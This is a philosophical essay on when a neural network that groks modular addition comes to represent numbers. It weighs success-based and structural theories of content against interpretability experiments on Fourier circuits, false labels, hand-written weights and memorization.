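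### A perfect circle in an untrained network

The usual method is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each entry of a vector by a fixed weight and adds the results. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a study in which probes recovered the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from language models' activations. Williams thinks results like this are not enough to show that a model represents the world, although researchers sometimes treat them as if they were. The adding network gives a particularly clear reason to agree with Williams.

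The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has 113 number vectors with 128 entries each. Before training, the entries are random, so the vectors are almost certain to be *linearly independent*, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. They would be dependent only if one vector fell exactly in the subspace that the others span. That subspace has at most 112 of the 128 dimensions, so it has no volume, and the probability that a random vector falls in it is zero.

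Let e(n) be the vector for the number n. Suppose we want a probe with weights w that gives the value y(n) for each number:

w · e(n) = y(n), for n = 0, 1, ..., 112

This gives 113 equations in 128 unknowns, which have a solution for any choice of y(n) because the vectors are independent. If we choose cos(2πn/113) for one probe and sin(2πn/113) for another, the two probes place the untrained network's numbers on a perfect circle, in the right order. The same works for any other frequency. We could also choose y(n) to be 1 for primes and 0 for the rest, or to be the height in metres of the nth building on some street.

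Finding the circle in a network's number vectors with a probe is not evidence that the network has learned anything about numbers. A better test would be to fit the probe to 90 of the numbers and test it on the other 23. The probe would fail on untrained vectors, because each random vector carries no information about the others, but it should succeed if the network has arranged its numbers on circles.

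It is also much harder to read the *sum* from an untrained network. If we add the vectors for a and b, a linear probe can produce only a function of a plus a function of b. The cosine of the sum's angle averages zero across every row and every column of the table, so such a probe would explain none of the cosine's variation. A probe on the 512 untrained hidden units can fit more functions, but with only 512 weights it would capture, on average, only about 4 percent of the variation in an arbitrary list of 12,769 values.

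A structural theorist could instead fix the relation in advance and require, for example, that distances between number vectors reflect the numbers' positions on the circles. Random vectors fail this test because they are all roughly the same distance apart. This test gives a surprisingly late date. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to measure how far a few frequencies dominated the number vectors. The coefficient stayed fairly flat during memorization and rose sharply only in cleanup, from about epoch 9,400.

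If content requires only resemblance, number content can therefore begin at the random start, at the end of memorization (when the weights already contain faint waves), or close to the jump, depending on which relation we pick. Resemblance alone gives us no reason to pick one relation over another.

### Resemblance that does some work

Most structural theorists now count a resemblance as a representation only if the system exploits it. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that resemblance can itself cause success. If changing how closely an inner structure matches its target changes how well the system performs, the match is causally relevant in the same sense as anything else we can test by intervening.

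Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, where each *place cell* fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting, chains of these cells fire in sequences that match possible routes, and the evidence suggests that the rat uses them to plan. If it picks the shortest chain that leads to food, it will take a short route, because cells that activate one another correspond to places that are close together. A cell that fired only when the rat was at the food would also be useful, but its use would not depend on any relation between cells.

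Shea counts a correspondence as exploitable only if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation V and the relation H matters to the system, given the system's function. The correspondence gives the vehicles content when it also explains how the system performs that function. Williams turns these requirements into two tests.

*Causal sensitivity* means that the relation among the vehicles affects later processing. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in shade. Williams adds that the processing has to respond to *relations* between activations, so it is not enough to show that changing an activation changes the output.

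*Success relevance* is the condition that the system does better when the correspondence is closer. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror those between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, their correspondence to the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

### The two tests during training

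The finished network passes both. It stops answering correctly when the key frequencies are removed, and another experiment bears directly on success relevance. Nanda and colleagues took the 433 hidden units that fitted their description well and kept only the part of each unit's activity that followed the angle of the sum. This made the hidden layer correspond more closely to the sums than it did after training, and the loss fell by 77 percent. Shea recommends looking for this kind of evidence, in which making a correspondence more exact improves performance.

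The untrained network fails both tests. A probe can find a circle in its number vectors, but the later layers do not combine angles on that circle.

The case is harder at the end of memorization. Shea requires a relation among the vehicles that exists independently of how later processing reacts to them. One could propose that V holds among three number vectors when the first two together cause the network to answer with the third number. This relation mirrors addition on every training pair, and the network's processing is certainly sensitive to it. But Shea rules out such relations because they consist only in how later processing reacts to the vehicles, and a look-up table would have them too. The angles in the Fourier circuit qualify because they are facts about the number vectors whatever the later layers do with them.

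The faint waves in the memorizing networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* might qualify as well. Swaroop's reconstruction established that they are present, but not that the network uses them. An experiment on the memorizing network itself could settle this:

1. For each hidden unit, find the strongest frequency in its weights for the first number.
2. At that frequency, change the starting angle of the wave in the unit's output weights by a random amount. All the waves keep their heights, but the answer wave's angle is no longer the sum of the other two.
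3. Measure the loss on the training pairs.
4. Start again from the saved network and make an equally large change to the output weights at some other frequency, where the angles did not line up in the first place.

The second change is needed as a control because a memorizing solution is spread over all the frequencies, so any disturbance will raise the loss somewhat. If breaking the alignment raises the loss by more than the control does, the network was already exploiting the waves when it had only just memorized its training pairs. If both changes raise the loss equally, the waves were present but the network was not exploiting them. Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller changes of angle would show whether the *degree* of alignment matters, as success relevance requires.

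The evidence of use is better during circuit formation. Excluded loss rises from about epoch 1,400, which means that the training answers increasingly depend on the waves. Exploitation therefore seems to begin thousands of epochs before held-out accuracy jumps, and also before the circles in the number vectors become neat. Shea can accept this order because he allows a system to exploit a correspondence that is only approximate. He also allows the correspondence to arise through the same learning that stabilizes its use, and mentions neural networks as a case where this may happen.

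Excluded loss is an indirect test of causal sensitivity, because Nanda and colleagues deleted waves from the output scores, while Williams's test concerns relations among the states that lead to those scores. A more direct test would take the network at, say, epoch 5,000 and rotate the vector for 40 by one step on each of the key circles, to the position for 41. If the network is exploiting the circles, the part of its output that comes from the circuit should move up by one for every pair containing 40, including pairs left out of training.

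What success means here is also unclear. The table below uses the simulation rules of Varma and colleagues, with a memorizing solution of strength 6 and a circuit of strength 4. It shows what would happen on the training pairs if an experimenter changed only the circuit.

| Change to the circuit | Loss on training pairs | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.245 | 100% |
| Halved | 0.037 | 100% |
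| None | 0.005 | 100% |
| Strengthened by half | 0.0007 | 100% |

Success depends on the circuit to some degree if it is measured by low loss. But if success means giving the right answer, the circuit makes no difference on the training pairs at this stage, because the memorizing solution alone would get them all right. A structural theorist who counts right answers would therefore have to wait to say that the network represents numbers until the circuit starts to determine its answers to held-out pairs, or until the memorizing solution has gone.

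The loss seems the better measure, because training responds to the loss and not to accuracy, and it keeps strengthening the circuit long after every training answer is right. On that measure, a theory that requires exploitation implies that number content begins during circuit formation, but not at a precise epoch. This is an inference from Shea's and Williams's requirements, since neither discusses the adding network.

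### How success gets into a structural theory

A structural theorist can't reach that date without first deciding what the network is supposed to achieve. Coelho Mollo sees this as a general dilemma. Theories of representation that don't appeal to purposes or functions attribute content far too easily, while theories that do must deal with the fact that functions are often indeterminate. The standard example is a toad that snaps at small dark moving things. The mechanism evolved because those things were usually insects and usually food, so its function alone doesn't determine whether the toad represents insects, food or moving dark spots.

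Williams accepts that content depends on success and uses training history to determine what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A language model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about how people usually complete the sentence. Williams would count "Warsaw" as a success if training had rewarded the model only for predicting the next word, but as a failure if human raters had rewarded true answers.

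By the same reasoning, the adding network's task is to match its labels. If the experimenters' program had mislabelled a pair, training would have pushed the network towards the wrong sum. The network could still have number content, because Williams also allows that a model could predict words *by* exploiting a correspondence with the world. Williams suggests finding out which correspondence a model exploits by making each one closer in turn and comparing the effects on performance. This works for capitals because the city that people mention most often with a country is not always its capital. In the standard experiment every label is the correct sum, so any change that brought the network closer to the sums would also bring it closer to the labels.

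A structural theorist who requires exploitation has the same difficulty as the success theorist in choosing between labels and sums. The two families are therefore less independent than the original puzzle suggested, because both need success and a standard for it. They still disagree about whether success is enough. On a theory that requires exploitation, the states of a network that gets the training pairs right have number content only if a resemblance to the numbers helps to explain how the network does so.

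### Which number is which

Even when a network fully exploits a structure, that structure does not determine which vector stands for which number. The 112 readings that posed a problem for the success theory, each of which multiplies every number by a fixed nonzero amount, also preserve the whole structure of addition, so mathematicians call them *automorphisms*. If f is a structure-preserving map from vectors to numbers, so is the map that assigns 2 × f(v) to each vector v. This second map assigns 2 to the vector that f assigns to 1.

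The circuit itself does not determine which labels are correct. With the usual labels, the network of Nanda and colleagues has circles at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we double all the labels and leave every weight unchanged, the same circles have frequencies 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26. Since a network's frequencies arise more or less by chance, neither list describes the network better.

Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, treats non-uniqueness as the characteristic problem of resemblance theories. He proposes that causal history determines which thing a representation refers to, and a preserved structure determines what the representation attributes to it. Shea points out that an unlabelled dot on a map can stand for a particular town because of its position relative to dots that have labels. Similarly, if a causal link tied a single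 vector to the number 1, it would follow which numbers the other vectors represent, since 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1 and so on. But numbers do not cause anything. The causal history of the vector for 1 leads back to a token, and from there to the experimenters who decided to call that token "1", so the vector would get its content from them.

A structural theorist can instead accept, like the success theorist, that the vectors stand only for positions in a system. This is a modest kind of number content, since it does not distinguish numbers from the hours on a 113-hour clock. But representing a number in modular addition was supposed to require no more than this, and the network can still make errors, because 62 is the wrong answer to 40 + 90 under every reading. The automorphisms therefore limit how specific the content can be, but they do not affect when it begins.

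### A map or an adding machine

A more serious objection comes from Shea's own later work, *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, which argues that philosophers have often confused structural representation with something weaker. In a structural representation, a relation between its parts has content. On a map, for example, the gap between two dots represents the distance between two towns.

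In the honeybee's dance, by contrast, more waggles mean that nectar is further away, so similar dances have similar contents. But a bee that follows one dance does not compare it with another, and nothing represents the relation between two distances. Shea calls such a system merely *organized*. He contrasts it with a *nominal* system like Paul Revere's lanterns. One lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by sea, but the number of lanterns served only to tell the signals apart.

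One of Shea's examples of mere organization is a circuit that adds. Two neurons represent numbers of objects by their firing rates, and a third neuron fires at the sum of their rates. The circuit is useful because firing rates combine as numbers do. But the relation between the first two neurons doesn't represent anything, and Shea concludes that the circuit is not a structural representation. If we replace firing rates with angles, his circuit looks very much like the Fourier circuit. When the network adds 40 and 90, it uses the vectors for those two numbers without comparing the vector for 40 with the vector for 41, and no state in it represents that 41 comes after 40.

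In the Pizza version of the circuit, the scores depend on the angle between the two input vectors, but this dependence only makes the sum harder to find. This relation therefore passes the test of causal sensitivity but not that of success relevance.

A defender of structural representation could appeal to Cummins's toy car, another of Shea's examples. A slot in a card steers the car around a track. As the car moves forward, a pin moves along the slot by a matching amount, and the shape of the slot at the pin's new position turns the wheels. Shea accepts that a suitably designed car would exploit a structural correspondence, because it uses distances along the card to determine its position on the track. The defender could say that the network does the same when it starts at the angle for 40 and moves on by the angle for 90 to arrive at 17.

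But the adding neurons seem the closer comparison. According to Shea, a step in a computation does not itself represent that a relation holds, because other steps cannot use that information. In the ideal Clock, the state that carries the angle for 17 is the same whether the inputs were 40 and 90 or 41 and 89. The network has no record that 17 is 90 steps after 40, so it could not use that fact for anything else.

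If this is right, the Fourier circuit is a poor example of structural representation in the strict sense, although mirroring still explains why it works. Shea notes that an organized system doesn't need luck to work in new cases. Even if nectar had never been 400 metres away while bees were evolving, a dance for that distance would send them to the right place, because one rule covers all the dances. The circuit gets held-out pairs right for the same reason.

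Shea's theory also allows content to rest on exploited correlations, without any mirroring. The memorizing network already exploits the correlation between each number vector and its token, so it could count as a nominal system, with 113 unrelated signals, like the lanterns. As on Dretske's theory, though, that correlation gives no reason to say that the signals are about numbers rather than tokens. Once the circuit forms, a single rule connects the vectors to what they stand for, and we can state that rule only by treating the tokens as numbers that add. On this reading, the vectors may have some content from the memorizing stage onwards, but that content becomes arithmetical only as the circuit comes into use.

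## Cases where structure and passing the check come apart in other ways

In ordinary grokking, every training label is the correct sum, and training builds the Fourier circuit. In that case, success and structural theories disagree mainly about when number content begins. Researchers have also trained networks on false sums, written a circuit into the weights by hand, and made a trained network lose its circuit. These networks raise other questions, such as which of two answers is the mistake.

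### Training on false sums

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing some of the labels with random numbers. Their standard network had one hidden layer of 500 units, each of which squared its input. In their main example, they used half of the 9,409 pairs for training and replaced 35 percent of the labels, which made about 1,630 of the training sums false.

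The result depended on the strength of weight decay.

| Weight decay per step | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on held-out sums | Answers to mislabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near 100% | Near 100% | The false label |
| 5% | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Sometimes the false label, sometimes the true sum |
| 15% | About 65% | Near 100% | The true sum |

Suppose the training set labels the pair 40 and 90 as 60, when the correct sum modulo 97 is 33. The network without weight decay answers 60, but the one with the most weight decay answers 33, even though the loss pushed it towards 60 at every step. A network can also answer 60 at first and 33 later in training. The networks with weight decay first reached high accuracy on both the training labels and the held-out sums, and only later stopped giving the false labels they had memorized.

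Doshi and colleagues separated the two mechanisms. They scored each hidden unit by how strongly a single wave dominated its weights. In networks trained without weight decay, the scores fell into two groups. They then removed units one at a time. When they started with the least wavelike units, the network stopped reproducing the false labels but stayed accurate on held-out sums and correctly labelled training pairs. When they started with the most wavelike units, held-out accuracy fell, and the network kept reproducing the false labels for longer than the correct ones.

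Some of the memorizing units also cancel small errors left over from the waves, so the two mechanisms are not completely separate. But both are visible in the output. On mislabelled pairs, the scores had one peak at the true sum and another at the false label, and the network's answer was whichever scored higher.

Not every network can learn the rule from data like these. With 30 percent false labels, the networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* almost never answered a held-out sum correctly. They trained on fewer pairs and used the logarithmic loss, which Doshi and colleagues found more sensitive to false labels than the squared-error loss in their main experiments.

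### Which answer is the mistake?

On the strictest success theory, a state's content is the condition for passing the checks actually made. The answer 60 is then right and 33 is a mistake. A network that has learned every false label makes no mistakes on the 1,630 mislabelled pairs, while a network that overrides all those labels gets every pair wrong. If addition is the standard, the first network gets every pair wrong and the second makes no mistakes. A network that memorizes the false labels and later drops them therefore gets worse on the strictest success theory, but better if addition is the standard.

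With correct labels, a success theorist could not tell whether the network's states were about labels or sums. Under the strict theory, false labels show that the states are about labels, because the truth of "the label is 60" guarantees that answering 60 will pass the check, while the truth of "40 + 90 is 33" does not guarantee that answering 33 will.

If even one label is false, a defender of number content cannot make all the rewarded answers true by assigning different numbers to the tokens, unless every token stands for 0. The correctly labelled pairs practically limit the possible readings to those that multiply every number by a fixed amount, and multiplying a false sum by a nonzero amount leaves it false.

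Appealing to checks that *would* have been made no longer helps either, because there is no single label that a held-out pair would have had. The experimenters' program would have given the pair the correct sum about 65.4 percent of the time and each wrong number about 0.4 percent.

Weaker success theories such as Nanay's do better, because they require only that a state's correctness make success more likely. On a randomly chosen training pair, the true sum passes the check 65.4 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for a number picked at random. Under them, the circuit's state for the sum can therefore be about numbers, and it can be correct even on a pair where the true answer fails the check.

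Structural theories that require exploitation imply a similar verdict. False labels test these theories better than ordinary grokking does, because a closer match to the sums could in principle hurt a network trained on some false labels. In the network without weight decay, removing the most wavelike units raised the training loss, so mirroring addition helped the network match its labels overall, even though the waves favour an answer other than the label on about a third of the training pairs.

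What a structural theorist should conclude about the answer 60 is less clear. If the output stands for the sum, 60 is a mistake. But if the circuit's state stands for the sum, 33, and the output stands only for the label, 60, then both are correct and the network has misrepresented nothing.

An experiment by Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, makes this second reading more plausible. They trained a four-layer transformer on ordinary sums of four-digit numbers, with false labels for 5 percent of the training examples. The label for 3012 + 2473, for instance, might be 7143 instead of 5485. The network first learned to give the true first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, and only later memorized the false digits. Du and colleagues then decoded its hidden states layer by layer. Just before the final layer, they could read off the true first digit for about half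 of the mislabelled sums and the false digit for about 10 percent. In the final layer, these figures were close to 0 and 100 percent.

Decoding the true digit does not prove that the network uses it, as the untrained network with a perfect circle showed. Du and colleagues directly tested whether a network used decodable information in another task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Removing information about the mentor from the hidden states also impaired the network's recall of memorized false answers, which it could have stored without working out who the mentor was. So in that task, at least, memorizing a false answer relied partly on the computation that normally leads to the true one.

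### Weights written by hand

Training is not the only way to get a Fourier circuit. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that make a network add, without using any training data. Each hidden unit i has a frequency k and two randomly chosen starting angles, φ and ψ. With θ = 2πk/p, its activity and its output weight towards the answer c are:

activity(i) = (cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ))²

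w(c, i) = cos(θc + φ + ψ)

Multiplying these and expanding gives several waves. One is ½ cos(θ(a + b − c)), in which the starting angles have cancelled. The others all still contain φ or ψ, so they differ randomly from unit to unit and largely cancel when the network adds up many units. The first wave remains, and it is the score that the trained circuit computes, which is highest when c is the sum.

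The network can add only by combining many units. A single unit's activity is never negative and its output weights are fixed, so whenever it is active, it pushes the output toward the same answer, whatever the input numbers are.

Swaroop built networks of this kind from scratch for addition modulo 97, with 40 random choices of starting angles at each size. The table gives their average accuracy with cosine weights.

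| Hidden units | Units with a cut-off at 0 | Units that square their input |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2% | 19.5% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 95.6% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 99.97% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 100% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100% |

With the cut-off at 0, each unit adds 0.135 on average to the right answer's score, with a standard deviation of about 0.48. The average total grows in proportion to the number of units, but the total's standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. The average total is therefore about 1.1 standard deviations with 16 units and about 4.5 with 256.

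Gromov found that training leads to nearly the same solution as the hand-written weights, with the same relation among the starting angles. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer units, because training adjusts the angles so that the unwanted waves cancel better.

If number content requires a history of correction, the hand-written weights have none, at least of their own, because no check shaped them. They can still have it if content depends only on present structure, or only on present success.

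Shea's theory is a partial exception, because it lets design, in place of learning, give a network a task function. Gromov and Swaroop meant their networks to add, so adding can count as a task function. But the content then depends on what the designers intended. If a random start happened to produce exactly these weights without any designer, the network would add just as well, but on Shea's theory it would have no task function and so no content.

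Such a network could acquire the missing history within a few hundred steps of training. Its answers would need little correction, but weight decay would start to shrink its weights. Minimizing the loss would counteract this shrinkage, because the circuit's answers keep the loss low. The circuit would then persist partly because it gives the right answers, which is the kind of stabilization that history-based theories require. On those theories, the network would begin to represent numbers while its structure and answers hardly changed.

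This looks odd, but someone who thinks a network's history matters can reply that without it, it is unclear what would make an answer wrong. The hand-written network with 256 cut-off units gets about 2 percent of the table wrong, or nearly 200 pairs. If that network had come about by chance, Kripke's sceptic would point out that it perfectly computes some other function, which differs from addition on those pairs.

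A structural theorist can answer that the input weights mirror addition exactly, and that the wrong answers come from waves that failed to cancel. This describes the mechanism fairly, but it treats one wave as the signal and the rest as noise mainly because that wave gives the correct sum. The reply is stronger if the theorist can identify the signal in another way, perhaps by its having the same form in every unit while the other waves vary at random.

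Gromov also gives an example in which the network has the complete structure but gets many answers wrong. The task is to add two numbers and then square the result, modulo p. The input weights are the same as before, so the hidden units carry the angle of the sum for every pair. But two different sums can have the same square. For instance, 3 and 94 both square to 9 modulo 97, and the hand-written output weights for the answer 9 can match only one of them. As a result, the network gets only about half of the pairs right. Trained networks avoid this by learning output weights that respond to both roots.

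If resemblance alone is enough, the hidden states in this network represent the sum for every pair. The case is harder to judge if the system must also exploit the resemblance, because the output weights use the angle correctly for only about half of the sums. A theorist could say that the states represent every sum and the errors come from the output weights, or that the states represent only the sums whose angles lead to right answers. The first view seems better, since the same rule produces all the angles.

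### A circuit that fades

Varma and colleagues made networks lose the circuit. They trained a transformer on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until it answered every pair correctly. Then they continued training on a small subset, using seven sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs and ten runs at each size. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at 100 percent, as their account of efficiency predicts.

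The change was a matter of degree. Some runs with 800 to 1,000 pairs settled at about 70 percent accuracy. Across the different sizes, the circuit's contribution to the right answer's score, relative to the memorizing part's, varied smoothly over six orders of magnitude. This measure tends to count some of memory's contribution as the circuit's.

A network that once had the circuit can also keep part of it on data that might not have been enough to build it. One network that Varma and colleagues trained from a random start reached about 70 percent with around 2,000 pairs. Networks that already had the circuit needed fewer than half as many.

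Whether content disappears in these runs depends on which checks, and which uses of the structure, a theory counts:

- **Passing the current checks.** Nothing changes on the remaining pairs, because the network passes every check before and after the cut. Whatever content success gave to those answers should survive, even though a different mechanism now produces them.
- **Being right over the whole table.** Number content ends when accuracy on the removed pairs falls, and the runs that settle at 70 percent are borderline cases.
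- **Exploiting a resemblance.** Number content fades as the answers come to depend less on the circuit. With the smallest subsets it is practically gone, but there is no precise moment at which it ends.
- **Resemblance alone.** The experiment leaves this open. Varma and colleagues measured the output scores, and the number vectors might keep their circles for some time after the scores stop depending on them.

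The full table included the pair 40 and 90, so training had once corrected the network on it. If the network now answers 62 instead of 17, a history-based theory can count this as a mistake, much as a person can forget a sum they once learned. An ordinary memorizing network that never trained on the pair could give the same wrong answer, and on the strictest version of the theory it would not have misrepresented anything, even though the two networks could be almost identical inside. A theorist who accepts this difference must also decide how long old corrections still count, since later training has shaped the first network to do something else.

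A network can also lose its ability to generalize when nobody changes the data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports such a loss after about ten million training steps without weight decay. The checks stayed the same throughout, so a success theorist could not attribute any loss of content to some checks having stopped. Doshi and colleagues instead used weight decay strong enough to shrink each weight by 20 percent per step. Their network generalized, then fell to chance on both training and held-out pairs. This case does little to separate the theories, because the network lost the structure and the success together.

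### The verdicts compared

No philosopher cited here has discussed these networks, so every verdict in the table is inferred from a theory. A question mark means the inference also depends on a choice the theory leaves open. The columns on false labels use the pair 40 and 90, whose sum modulo 97 is 33 but whose label is 60.

| What number content requires | Memorizing stage, correct labels | False labels learned | False labels overridden | Hand-written weights | After the cut to a small subset |
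|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the checks actually made | Yes, on training pairs, unless the content is about labels (?) | No, content is about labels; 60 is right | No, content is about labels; 33 is a mistake | No | Yes, on remaining pairs, unless the content is about labels (?) |
| Being right over the whole table now | No | Borderline, with 83% of the table right (?) | Yes; 33 is right | Yes, with enough units | No |
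| Exploited resemblance with a history of correction | Depends on whether the network uses the faint waves (?) | Yes; the circuit is right about 33 | Yes; 33 is right | Only through the designer | Fades |
| Exploited resemblance, no history needed | Depends on whether the network uses the faint waves (?) | Yes; the circuit is right about 33 | Yes; 33 is right | Yes | Fades |
| Number vectors on neat circles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not known |

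The theories differ more sharply over false labels than over ordinary grokking. When every label is correct, a success theorist who thinks the date for number content is too early can require more right answers, which moves the date closer to the structural theorist's. With false labels, requiring more right answers doesn't help to decide between 33 and 60, because one first has to say what makes an answer right. The strict success theory and the structural theory then imply opposite verdicts on the same answer from the same finished network.

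The hand-written weights separate theories that require a history from those that don't, and both groups include success theories and structural theories. The false labels don't perfectly separate success theories from structural ones either, since a success theory as weak as Nanay's also implies that the circuit is right about 33. They isolate the theory on which correctness depends only on the checker.

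## Whether the transition brings understanding rather than content

The theories compared so far disagree about when the network's states begin to represent numbers. Another possibility is that the states already represented numbers before grokking, and that grokking changes something else. A network that goes from recalling 3,830 sums to working out all 12,769 has gained a general ability, and perhaps it has come to understand addition. If nothing else changes, a success theorist can say that the states had number content in the memorizing stage and still accept that something important happens later.

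This reading also makes sense of the network's early mistakes. When the memorizing network is given 40 and 90 and answers 62, we could say that it has a false state about those two numbers because it does not yet understand how numbers add.

### Right answers from a stored table

The best-known argument for separating right answers from intelligence is in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines a machine that can keep up a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every typed conversation that fits in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence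 of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He argues that being able to give sensible answers is not enough, because how a system produces them also matters. He says the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, and that this would be equally true if it had come about by a cosmic accident instead of being programmed.

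One objection is that nobody could build the machine, since it would need more stored conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that it only has to be logically possible. A table for modular addition could actually be built, since all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would fit into about 11 kilobytes. The table would give the same answer as the finished circuit for every pair. Anyone who thinks that the circuit understands addition and the table does not must therefore appeal to how they produce their answers, as Block does. The memorizing network is an easier case, because its failures on new pairs already show that it lacks something.

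Block's argument does not directly count against content. A printed table of sums has entries that are true or false, though nobody thinks the paper is intelligent. But the table gets its content from the people who write and read it, and the question is whether the network's states have content of their own. Block says little about this beyond a remark in a footnote that his machine "has no mental states". Even if he is right, a state may not have to be mental in his sense to represent something. On Shea's theory, for example, the firing of single cells in a rat's brain has content, though we would not normally call it a thought.

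The argument does pose a problem for a success theory that requires only right answers over the whole table. On that theory, the 11-kilobyte file would have number content as much as the circuit does. A success theorist could accept that the file's whole answers have number content. But the network has a reusable state for the number 40 and the file doesn't, so the theorist still has to explain what makes that state about 40.

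### From separate facts to one rule

Two recent philosophical accounts describe the transition in terms of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding.** A model has a single internal feature that unifies the different ways in which something can appear. One language model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.
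- **State-of-the-world understanding.** The model links such features into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco.
- **Principled understanding.** The model stops relying on memorized facts and uses a compact circuit that captures the rule connecting them.

Addition modulo 113 is their main example of principled understanding. They argue that the Fourier circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. For instance, it relies on true geometrical facts and brings many sums under one principle, which lets the network answer new sums.

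Beckmann and Queloz do not discuss whether the memorizing network's number vectors are about numbers. Their three levels suggest that the vectors are, because the transition starts from memorized facts such as 55 + 71 = 13, and on their account facts consist of linked features. But their description of features suggests that the vectors are not, because a feature is supposed to unify different appearances of the same thing. The vector for 40 has nothing to unify, since the number 40 reaches the network only as the token for 40.

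The sum 17, by contrast, appears in 113 forms, including 40 + 90 and 41 + 89. Only the finished circuit has a common state for these pairs. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, then, the circuit seems to bring a new feature as well as a new principle, though they do not draw this conclusion. If it is right, gaining understanding and gaining content are partly the same event in this network, and we cannot use one to explain away the other.

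In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), Freeborn describes the change as a move from fragmented to unified understanding. In a fragmented model, separate parts handle separate cases, and evidence that one part is right is not evidence that the others are. In a unified model, one simple structure covers the whole domain. Freeborn argues that networks tend to find fragmented solutions first and stay with them, because once a network gets the training answers right, the loss provides little pressure to reorganize. Unification generally requires a domain with a simple rule to discover and some pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay.

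Freeborn overstates the contrast in places. He writes that the memorizing network handles each training pair with a dedicated response, but the pairs share hidden units and number vectors. He also says that without weight decay the network would keep memorizing indefinitely, although Power and colleagues' best-known run generalized without it. The main contrast still holds, because only the circuit applies one rule to every pair.

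In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn uses compression to make the contrast more exact. In the limiting case, a system memorizes if the length of its description grows with the number of examples and not with the complexity of the rule behind them. This must be a description of what the network does, not of its stored weights. The network of Nanda and colleagues has about 226,000 weights at both stages, which would take up about 900 kilobytes at 32 bits each, some 80 times as much as the complete table of sums. The description of what the network does becomes shorter, since five cosines are nearly enough to describe the finished network's scores but not a memorizing network's.

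Freeborn also proposes testing for memorization by changing something that should not affect the answer and checking whether the system's answer stays the same. For addition, we could replace 40 + 90 with 41 + 89. If the original pair is in the training set, the new pair has about a 30 percent chance of being there too. A memorizing network would therefore keep its answer only about 30 percent of the time, while the finished network would keep it every time.

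Freeborn comes closer than Beckmann and Queloz to saying that the network was about numbers from the start of training. He sets aside the general problem of what makes a state about something, but he requires *bridge principles*, which are stable links between parts of a model and parts of what it models. For modular addition, they include the assignment of a token to each number and the rule that the highest-scoring answer is the network's answer. These stay the same throughout training, so if they were enough for content, grokking would leave content unchanged.

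However, they would also give number content to the untrained network, and that content would come from the experimenters, who chose which token to call 40. Freeborn asks for more. He says a model's variables are about the target in a minimal sense when they covary systematically with it and the system might use this covariation to make predictions. He does not say whether a memorizing network meets that condition.

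### Knowing a sum by rote

The strongest support for content before the transition comes from human rote memory. Suppose a woman learned by rote that 7 × 8 = 56 and has forgotten how to work it out. When she recalls it, she is surely thinking about 7, 8 and 56, and if she says 54 she has made a mistake about those numbers. If recall is enough for her to think about numbers, a structural theorist needs a good reason to deny that it is enough for the network.

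One possible reason is that she can combine what she remembers with other knowledge and skills. She can count to 56, knows that it is more than 50, and could use it to check whether there are enough chairs for seven tables of eight, while the memorizing network can do none of this.

Freeborn's example of rote learning supports this reply, although he uses it for another purpose. He describes a mathematics student who memorizes sums such as 7 + 5 = 12, and says that she learns nothing from this about 8 + 5. That is hard to believe of a real student, who knows that 8 is one more than 7. Her sums would be as isolated as the network's only if she could not count, and then it would be much less clear that she was thinking about numbers.

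Block mentions someone who speaks only English but memorizes replies in Chinese. Similarly, the woman could memorize a multiplication table in an unfamiliar script without knowing that the signs were numerals. She would give the right answers, but it would be odd to say that she was thinking about 56. If she knew they were numerals, she could at least think about whatever number a sign stood for, but the network cannot do even that.

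This reply may rule out too much, because the finished network can't count chairs or tell which of two quantities is larger either. If number content depends on abilities like these, the network never represents numbers, even after it forms the Fourier circuit. A structural theorist who uses the reply must therefore say which abilities matter and why the circuit provides them.

Comparing sizes probably does not matter, because adding the same amount to two modular numbers can reverse their order. Counting has a closer counterpart, which is to start at 0 and keep adding 1 until we return to 0. An experimenter could test this by giving the network 0 and 1, then repeatedly giving it its last answer and 1. The finished network would go through all 113 numbers in order. The memorizing network has trained on only about 30 percent of the sums needed, so on average it would give fewer than one correct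 answer before its first mistake.

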